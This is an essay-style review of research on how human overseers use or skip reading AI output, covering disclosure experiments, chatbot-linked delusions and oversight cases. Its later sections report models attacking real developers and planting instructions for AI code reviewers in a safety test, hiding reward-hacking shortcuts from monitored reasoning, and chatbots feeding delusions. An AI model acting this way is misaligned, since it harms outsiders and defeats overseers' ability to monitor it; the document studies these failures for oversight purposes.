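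Correcting the error would be better than withholding the number, but it may be hard. The participants had already received instructions and 50 worked examples, and had passed a comprehension test. About 48 per cent of them improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. A 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which the researchers cite, found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. An employer could test for that ability when choosing who should see AI output.

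### How to decide what to show

Comparing a full prediction with none doesn't test the options in between. A designer could show only confident predictions, round predictions to the nearest ten, or replace them with coloured lights. There are too many such disclosure policies to test each one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) found a way to compare them all from one set of measurements.

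People have to classify statements as true or false with help from an AI. V(*x*) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. If the system's designer uses the same message for several different assessments, the person can respond only to their average. The person's accuracy is then V at that average, instead of the average of V over the separate assessments.

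Suppose the AI assigns 55 per cent to half of all statements and 75 per cent to the other half. The designer can show the figure for each statement or only the average, 65 per cent. The table gives invented accuracies for two kinds of reader.

| What the reader learns | Steady reader | Reader who stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 64% right | 80% right |
| 75 per cent | 74% right | 75% right |
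| Average over both, if the designer shows the figures | 69% | 77.5% |
| Only the average, 65 per cent | 67% right | 80% right |

The steady reader does better with the separate figures because, on a graph of her accuracy, the value at 65 lies below the straight line between the values at 55 and 75. A curve that lies below such lines everywhere is called convex, and when V is convex, showing every assessment is better than merging any of them.

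The other reader gets 80 per cent right when she looks statements up, but once the AI's confidence reaches 75 per cent, she copies its answer instead. Hiding the separate figures keeps her checking. Her V at 65 lies above the straight line, so V isn't convex, and withholding the figures raises her accuracy by 2.5 points. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something similar in 2022 in an experiment with recruiters, who made less effort with a more precise AI and were less accurate overall.

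The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or the mix of assessments behind an average. This assumption fails if, for instance, the statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. A message of "50 per cent" might then average over obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, which people would classify well without help.

### Five policies for fact-checkers

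Agarwal and colleagues measured V in July 2024 by showing 1,501 Americans the assessments of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Each participant judged whether each of 30 statements was true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based database, and about 65 per cent were true. Participants, unlike the model, could search the web.

V was roughly convex, which favours showing people every assessment. But people did worse than they would have by copying the AI when its assessment was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and better when it was in between. At an assessment of 50 per cent, where the AI was no better than chance, people were right 62 per cent of the time.

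From these measurements the researchers predicted the accuracy of several policies, and in September 2024 they tested five on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The AI when it is confident, people from 33 to 69 per cent | The AI's assessment | 74.9% |
| The AI when it is confident, people from 40 to 67 per cent | Only the average for their statements, 57 per cent | 74.7% |
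| People | One of three figures: 24, 57 or 81 per cent | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of these results. They were furthest off for people who saw no assessment, who did better than predicted. This was probably because statements that were easy for the AI were slightly easier for them too.

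The effect of withholding the AI's assessment depends on who decides. If people judge every statement, withholding it lowers their score by about 3.5 points. If the AI decides the statements it is confident about, withholding its assessment of the others lowers the score by 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An assessment near 50 per cent contains little information, so withholding it makes little difference.

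Reducing the assessment to three figures also did not measurably worsen decisions. An overseer worried about what a system could do with a long answer might limit it to three permitted signals, as in a low-bandwidth oracle. In this task, she would have decided just as well with that limit.

People put in less effort when they saw the AI's assessment. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was at 50 per cent. This slightly reduced the quality of their own evidence, but by much less than the assessment added. Their main mistake was overconfidence in what they found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to their accuracy, while correcting their slight distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists made the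 opposite mistake. They weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

Researchers can use the same V to estimate results for newer models without another experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4 per cent of a sample of statements correctly with web search. The best policy would still leave 13.9 per cent of statements for people to decide, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. If people saw Sol's assessments and decided everything themselves, they would be right 83.0 per cent of the time.

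These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They also understate the model's accuracy, since in 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked, the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous. Even so, they indicate how much more accuracy people lose by not looking when the model is better. People without any assessment were right 68.9 per cent of the time, so withholding Sol's assessments from people who have to decide would lower their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4o's.

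### A yes or no instead of a score

Fact-checkers did equally well with three figures and with the exact assessment. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found a case in which people did better with less information. They recruited 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or refuse applications from a set of real loans whose outcomes were known. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one.

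Without AI, the specialists were right 67.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 66 per cent they would have achieved by approving everyone. When they saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, they reached 69.8 per cent, too small a gain to rule out chance. When they saw only whether the score was above 50, they reached 73.8 per cent and decided about 7 per cent faster than with the full score.

Less information can improve a decision. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application and would approve it only if its score were at least 65. If she sees that the score is 55, she refuses, although the evidence favours approval. If she learns only that the score is above 50, she has to consider all the applications in that group, and their average might be 78, which is enough to persuade her. Withholding the exact score can also make a decision worse. If an application looks terrible to her, a score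 of 95 might change her mind while "above 50" would not. The yes-or-no message leads to better decisions overall if cases like the first are common enough.

The position of the cut also matters. Because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, the best decision was to approve whenever repayment was more likely than not. With the cut at 30 or 70 instead of 50, specialists did about as well as without AI.

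The two teams explain their different results differently. Dreyfuss and Hoong point to the settings and to the assumptions behind each method. The fact-checking method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, which they say fails when people and the AI draw on overlapping information, as in the loan experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who ran the fact-checking experiment, point to what the people in each experiment knew. The loan AI had used everything in the application, so the specialists had nothing to add and should have always followed it, which would have made them right 82 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no message works well there because it gets people to follow the AI more often. The fact-checkers could look things up that GPT-4o could not, and a yes-or-no message would have made it harder for them to weigh its answer against what they found.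 The researchers calculate that if their aim had been to make people follow the AI, a yes-or-no message would have been best in their experiment too.

This makes the loan result less useful for oversight than it first appears. Part of an overseer's job is to notice what the system missed or left out. A message designed to increase how often she follows the system helps only if she has nothing to add and the system is right more often than she is.

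Braghieri (2026) shows in *Paternalistic Information Design* that some coarse messages can lead a biased reader to the best decision without losing any of the information's value. But redesigning information does least to correct a biased reader in the decisions where the information would help a perfect reader most, which is a more general reason for caution.

The loan experiment also bears on the advice to form one's own view before reading. In most cases the specialists estimated the probability of repayment before they saw the AI's message. In a random tenth of cases they gave an estimate only at the end, and in another random tenth they saw the AI's message before the application. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions, though with so few cases of each kind, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Writing down a view first still leaves a record of what changed it,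 but these results give no reason to expect better final decisions.

### When people and AI together do worse than one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of such experiments, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

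A person can improve by seeing AI output and still count as a loss in this average, because it compares the combination with the better of the person and the AI alone. Suppose a person gets 60 per cent of cases right alone, the AI gets 80, and the person gets 75 after seeing the AI's answer. She gains 15 points but is still 5 points short of the AI, so the combination counts as a loss. The loan specialists with the full score and the fact-checkers with the full assessment both fit this pattern. The average is therefore better evidence on whether to let the better party decide alone than on whether a person who must decide should look at the AI's output.

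A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. It uses AI agents to find new experiments, extract the results and update the average. The gap could have widened because better AI systems set a higher standard for the combination to meet, even if people have not become worse at using AI.

A formula can combine diagnoses from doctors and AI systems without either seeing the other's answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes.

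Pooling is less promising in the fact-checking task. A formula that used people's final probabilities as well as the AI's would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.9 per cent for the best policy the researchers tested. Pooling also creates a new problem, because people who want a particular outcome can exaggerate their answers to pull the result their way.

### Separate jobs for doctors and machines

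Some researchers have concluded that doctors and AI should divide the work. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol made this case in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out their three arrangements:

- The AI goes first, for instance by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.

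- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.

- A rule sorts the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others, and both work on the rest.

The radiology experiment most strongly supports sorting cases between radiologists and the AI, since it found few X-rays that radiologists read best when they could see the AI's prediction. It gives less support to having the AI summarize the patient's records first. The experiment gave radiologists the original clinical notes, and the benefit it measured may not carry over to an AI summary of them. A radiologist who relies on such a summary is still reading AI output and may not know what it left out.

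Rajpurkar describes radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". He and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programmes that test different ways of dividing work between doctors and AI, and to publish the results, including the effects on patients. These trials matter because experiments on old X-rays can't show how doctors' skills and attention change after years without easy cases. Rajpurkar and Topol also suggest that hospitals switch between arrangements. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI review chest X-rays first at night, and have doctors review them first when teaching.

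### If the AI may not be honest

All these experiments used an AI whose honesty was not in question. The fact-checking researchers calibrated GPT-4o against tens of thousands of statements with known answers. An overseer deciding whether to drop an approval step has no comparable record of past decisions, and a system could look well calibrated on ordinary cases but act differently when it had something to gain. The participants also saw only a number or a short message, whereas an AI writing a sixty-page report can choose which facts to include and answer objections.

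Much of the benefit of leaving output unread in these experiments came from letting the AI decide. Under the best policy for the fact-checkers, more than half of the statements never reached a person. That is sensible when the AI is honest and people misuse its advice, but it is not a safety measure when the AI is under suspicion. The overseer's equivalent would be letting the system make every change it was confident about. She would give up the approval step for those changes, which is most of what the report was asking for, and the system could then get a change past her just by reporting high confidence.

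For a distrusted system, the useful comparisons are therefore those in which people decide every case. In those comparisons, the radiologists gained nothing on average from an honest assessment, the loan specialists gained between 2 and 6 points depending on its form, and the fact-checkers gained about 3.5. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, readers lost 15 points to deceptive advice from Claude. If an honest output adds 3.5 points and a deceptive one subtracts 15, reading helps on average as long as fewer than about 19 per cent of outputs are deceptive. If honest output adds nothing, as in radiology, even a small risk of deception makes reading a mistake.

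The 19 per cent threshold is at most a rough guide, because the participants and tasks were so different. It would also change with the quality of the system. With the 14-point gain estimated for Sol, reading would be worthwhile by the same calculation until nearly half of the outputs were deceptive. But a more capable system might also mislead people more effectively when it was dishonest, and none of these experiments measured how much accuracy its readers would then lose.

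## What observation of systems in use shows

The experiments don't show how often AI text misleads people in ordinary use. Records of real systems come closer to showing this. Journalists, doctors and developers have documented people who seem to have been harmed by reading AI output. Testers and auditors have also documented faults that they understood only because someone read the output.

### An engineer won over by the model he was testing

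In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. He also talked with it about religion and its rights, and came to believe that it was sentient. Nitasha Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that he had presented his case to Google's executives, who investigated and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his complaints about Google to congressional staff. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

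The Lemoine case is the closest public example of an overseer being persuaded by the system she is judging. Lemoine's job was to look for faults in LaMDA. The model could persuade him without planning to, because his own questions led towards the answers he got. In one, he assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When Tiku asked the model whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no, and Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one. A tester who can explain away unwelcome answers like that will learn nothing from reading more output.

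Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Blake Lemoine's that the model was sentient. That would put the rate below 1 per cent, though it counts only people who spoke up. Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, so the same conversations might not have convinced another tester. His belief also did little harm to Google's decisions about the model, because he couldn't release it and his superiors could overrule him. Google had that protection without having to stop its staff from reading LaMDA's output.

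### Delusions during long conversations

Doctors have described more serious harm among members of the public. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her about her sanity. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication and going back to both the stimulants and the chatbot.

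In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) studied over 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21 per cent of theirs. These claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations. The logs show what the chatbots contributed, which a patient's later account could not. But everyone in the study had volunteered because of a bad experience, so it can't show how many people have equally long conversations and come to no harm.

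A Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 people in psychiatric care for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, including worsened delusions. That is about 0.07 per cent, but chatbot use could appear in the records only if a doctor asked about it or the patient mentioned it.

### Rates from the developers' own traffic

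Developers can gather statistics across all their users. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, used an automated classifier to assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Both sets of figures cover older models than the ones people use now.

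| Developer | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in a given week with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users in a given week who may be too emotionally attached to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
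| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |

OpenAI's first figure amounts to about 560,000 people a week. Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 is nearly the same fraction, but of conversations rather than people. If someone has 20 conversations a week and each carries that risk independently, the chance that at least one is affected is about 1.5 per cent.

Neither set of figures shows how many people a chatbot harmed. Psychosis was common long before chatbots. In 2018, Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues pooled surveys from many countries and found that about 4 people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder in a given year. If ChatGPT's users resemble everyone else, about 3.2 million of them would have such a disorder anyway, nearly six times the number that OpenAI's estimate implies for a week. The estimate is therefore compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis,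 but also with their causing a great deal, since many people with a psychotic disorder will show no sign of it to a chatbot in any particular week.

Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less and writes more, so she may spend the night talking to a chatbot. A doctor who sees her a week later learns of both the heavy use and the illness, but may be unable to find out which came first.

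Even setting aside the question of cause, rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI itself warned. Suppose 300 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that finds all 300 but wrongly flags one in every 2,500 of the others will add about 400 false alarms. The measured rate will be 0.07 per cent, and more than half of the people flagged will have shown no such signs.

Randomised trials can show cause, but they are usually too small to detect harms this rare. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different styles of chatbot and conversation for four weeks to study loneliness and dependence. New psychotic illness affects roughly 27 people in 100,000 a year, so a group that size would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including even one new case in four weeks. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run a better test by changing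 the model's behaviour for a random tenth of them and comparing the rates.

The case reports show that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief over weeks of conversation. They are weaker evidence about an overseer reading a finished report, who isn't confiding in the system and can close the document. In the persuasion trials, too, conversation changed people's views more than a single message did. Both sets of findings support limiting long exchanges with a system more than they support refusing to read what it has written.

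### What readers found in a British safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. In July 2026, some of the models acted against real people and organisations instead. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its generally released models were switched off.

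AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team discovered the incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, not by reading transcripts. The Record reports that AISI contained the incident within an hour and then reviewed all 122 test runs, which came to more than 212,000 messages. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI knew from the alarm that data was leaving, but it needed the transcripts to learn that models had targeted outsiders, and which models had done it. If it had erased them unread, it would have been unable to explain the traffic and would have had no reason to suspect anything worse than a faulty setting.

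XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that an independent developer outside AISI had meanwhile read part of the output too, examining the submitted code and warning that it was malicious. The model responded with reassuring explanations and tried again, but the project never accepted the code. The project had received both the code and the model's assurances about it, and was safe because somebody checked the code. An overseer given a proposed change and a sixty-page report arguing for it could likewise read the change closely and the report only afterwards, or not at all.

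An AI reader would not necessarily have been safer. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs, and that in five of them the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions to steer that reviewer.

Reading the model's reasoning would have been less useful than examining its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. A reviewer who took the written reasoning at face value might have treated the case as an honest misunderstanding. The researchers warn that such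 justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model writes that it believes it is in a simulation.

Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved much better in the same situation. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Reading more test transcripts won't settle this, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same transcripts as one that always behaves well. The improvement also isn't general, since in September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this sort in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has since warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties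 that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, is low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version, which contains more than the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

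The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone could have read all of the public version, reasoned well from it, and still been too confident in the monitoring.

Reduced reading directly leaves the public less informed. A reader can allow for the fact that a company has removed a passage, but she can't tell from a black bar whether the passage is reassuring or alarming. Companies sometimes have good reason to remove such passages, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. If a few outsiders read the full text and publish their conclusion, most of the details stay private and the public can still correct its estimate of how alarming the missing passage is.

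How much outside reviewers can correct depends on their access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, without the access that later reviewers were to have, so their doubts arose from examples Anthropic had selected for an internal document. A reviewer free to choose her own transcripts might have found better or worse ones. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points of wording and method.

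Anthropic acknowledges in the public version that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. If so, the problem is in the transcripts themselves, and wider access to them would not fix it.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

The AISI and METR cases support reading, but an overseer can accept them and still worry that reading the text will spoil it. Google published evidence on this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that was meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

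With the penalty, the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and thought the penalty a success.

This was an accident in one training run, so by itself it is modest evidence about other models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect on purpose in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Together, the results give good reason to think the penalty caused the omission.

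The penalty was part of an automatic training process and would have had the same effect if no Google employee had ever opened a transcript, so the result is not a reason to leave the reasoning unread. Reading puts no such pressure on the text as long as it doesn't affect the reward. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

| | Reasoning affects the reward | Reasoning doesn't affect the reward |
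|---|---|---|
| People read it | They read text that training has taught the model to clean up | They see most of the shortcuts that the model mentions |
| Nobody reads it | The model still learns to clean up the text | The text stays informative, but nobody learns from it |

The top right-hand policy is the best of the four, but it takes discipline, because a team that reads about a shortcut will want to stop it, and the quickest way is to penalise reasoning that mentions it. The team can instead repair the task so that the shortcut is no longer rewarded, or write a check that detects the shortcut in the finished work. Both fixes change which actions are rewarded, without rewarding or penalising the model's account of them.

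Even if no reward has ever depended on a model's reasoning, the model might write it guardedly because it knows from its training data that people study such reasoning. The Google run doesn't show how large that effect is, because it changed the reward but not who read the reasoning. So far, the demonstrated danger comes from penalties, which an overseer can remove while still reading the text.

### Why both counts are too low

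People misled by a text are poorly placed to report it. Sharma and colleagues found that users generally rated conversations that could distort their beliefs or values more highly than other conversations. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or instructions, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well. The public hears about the cases that end in hospital, in court or in a newspaper. Lemoine is famous because he announced his conclusion. If a model's report persuaded an engineer to quietly relax a test, the only trace would be a decision that looked like her own judgement, and she would probably describe it that way herself.

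The developers' rates do not fill this gap because they are based on signs of crisis. They would not include a manager who approved a bad proposal after reading a persuasive argument for it. They may still overstate some harms, since many of the flagged users would have been ill anyway.

Faults in unread output are missing from the record because nobody can report them without opening the transcripts. Anthropic noticed the transcripts containing its fourth incident of unauthorised access only while assembling material to share with METR. Without that preparation, the incident might still be unknown. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's response extended to a backlog of older transcripts, close to four million messages, that might contain similar undetected behaviour.

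Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The searchers also already knew what such incidents looked like, so they could have been much worse at finding a kind that nobody had yet seen.

Both records are incomplete, for different reasons, so an overseer can't decide whether to read by comparing their lengths. She could estimate the missing harms by having a colleague who has not seen the AI's text decide a random sample of the same cases again. She could estimate the missing faults by reading a random sample of what would otherwise go unread. But even if she reads 300 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 contain a fault she would recognise,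 which in an archive of 481 million could still mean up to about 4.8 million faulty transcripts.

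## Ways of reading less

An overseer who reads a sample of 300 transcripts out of 481 million has to oversee the rest some other way. She can have a program or another model process the text, or she can set rules for how people read it. The measures below guard against different risks, and most have had little testing.

| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
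| A program checks a proof | False steps in an argument | Loss of understanding, and it works only for claims that someone can state formally | Heavy use in mathematics |
| A model filters, rewrites or shortens the text | Dangerous details, emotive wording, sheer length | Errors and omissions that the reader can't see | Some on summaries, few on persuasion |
| A model summarises many conversations at once | Overload, and exposure to private or harmful text | Rare cases disappear | Tests on artificial conversations |
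| The model that makes the plan never sees outside text | Instructions hidden in that text | About one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise complete | Tests on a standard set of tasks |
| Staff limit when and how they read | Gradual persuasion and dependence | Time, and some useful help | No controlled tests |

### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians have the most developed method of accepting a text without reading it. Someone writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean, the most widely adopted of these languages, as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally verify everything.

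In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used Lean to avoid reading an AI system's output. As he recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a colleague sent him a 12-page document in which OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard immediately replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line version from Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned the file to make sure it would not delete anything on his computer. Then he checked that the statement used only concepts from Lean's main library, that it really claimed a counterexample, and that the kernel accepted the proof. The checks took less than five minutes.

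Reading the document would have taken longer and might have been less reliable. Shortly before, Buzzard had read through an AI-written account of a related theory and missed a false claim that a tool for writing Lean proofs then found.

OpenAI's larger release that autumn is weaker evidence for the same point than it seems. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers did not. But even if the code made no difference, a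 single mistake would have had about a 55 per cent chance of falling in a paper without it. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign.

### The statement still has to be read

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the reader cares about. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that if *n* is at least 3, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

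That mistake is fairly harmless because it blocks the proof, but mistakes that make a claim too easy to prove are dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of problem collections for Lean, describes theorems whose conditions can never hold, such as one about a number that is both less than and greater than zero. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such a number, because no such number exists.

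Lean can also cause trouble by giving a function a value where mathematicians leave it undefined. For example, it defines a number divided by zero as zero. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing Lean proofs, reports errors of this kind. Suppose an overseer asks for a proof that the average loss per incident in a system's log is below some limit. If the log contains no incidents, Lean computes the average as 0 and the claim holds, even if the log is empty because somebody switched it off.

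A correct proof can also establish something other than the intended theorem. *ProofVMM* describes an AI agent that produced 21 theorems the kernel accepted, but none helped prove its target. The agent spent several turns on results about 1,152 input vectors before it checked the project's files and found that 1,152 was the number of coefficients in a polynomial. An overseer who saw only "21 theorems checked" would have greatly overestimated its progress. Similarly, in OpenAI's release, around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code did more, but someone who counted Lean files instead of reading the statements would have assumed that it did.

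How much reading remains depends on the subject. Buzzard needed only a few minutes because the library already contained every concept in the statement. The company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the existence of a proof. The proof is good evidence against a wrong definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and nobody could prove it. It is not evidence against a definition so loose that it lets extra groups onto the list, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

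An overseer can read less by writing the formal statement herself before the system starts work. She might ask for a proof that no change to the software can switch off the log, and then read only the statement and the kernel's verdict on the proof. As with a low-bandwidth oracle, the verdict gives the system almost no way to persuade her. But she can't ask for a proof that dropping the approval step is safe, because nobody can write a formal statement that covers everything she means by "safe".

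### Whether to trust the checker

People who skip the argument depend on the kernel, and AI has proved good at finding bugs in it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. In response, Lean now has a single command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others, so a false proof would have to get past all five (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

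Claude models, heavily supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it accepts no contradictions, provided that set theory contains none. The official kernel checked that proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely. People can therefore rely on checkers that AI wrote without reading the code line by line, although they still rely on the official kernel and on Breitner's judgement that the proof covers the right property.

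A system that can't find a proof might look for a bug in Lean's kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Still, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians chose con-leche to help check it. They had good reason to be careful, since an author would gain much more from a false proof of a famous conjecture than from one of a minor lemma.

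Checking can also require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What readers lose by skipping the argument

A reader can learn from a checked proof that a claim is true without understanding why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When mathematicians read, discuss and simplify a new proof, they find methods that work elsewhere and eventually turn them into something students can learn.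 The medallists fear that a stream of true-or-false verdicts will cut this process short.

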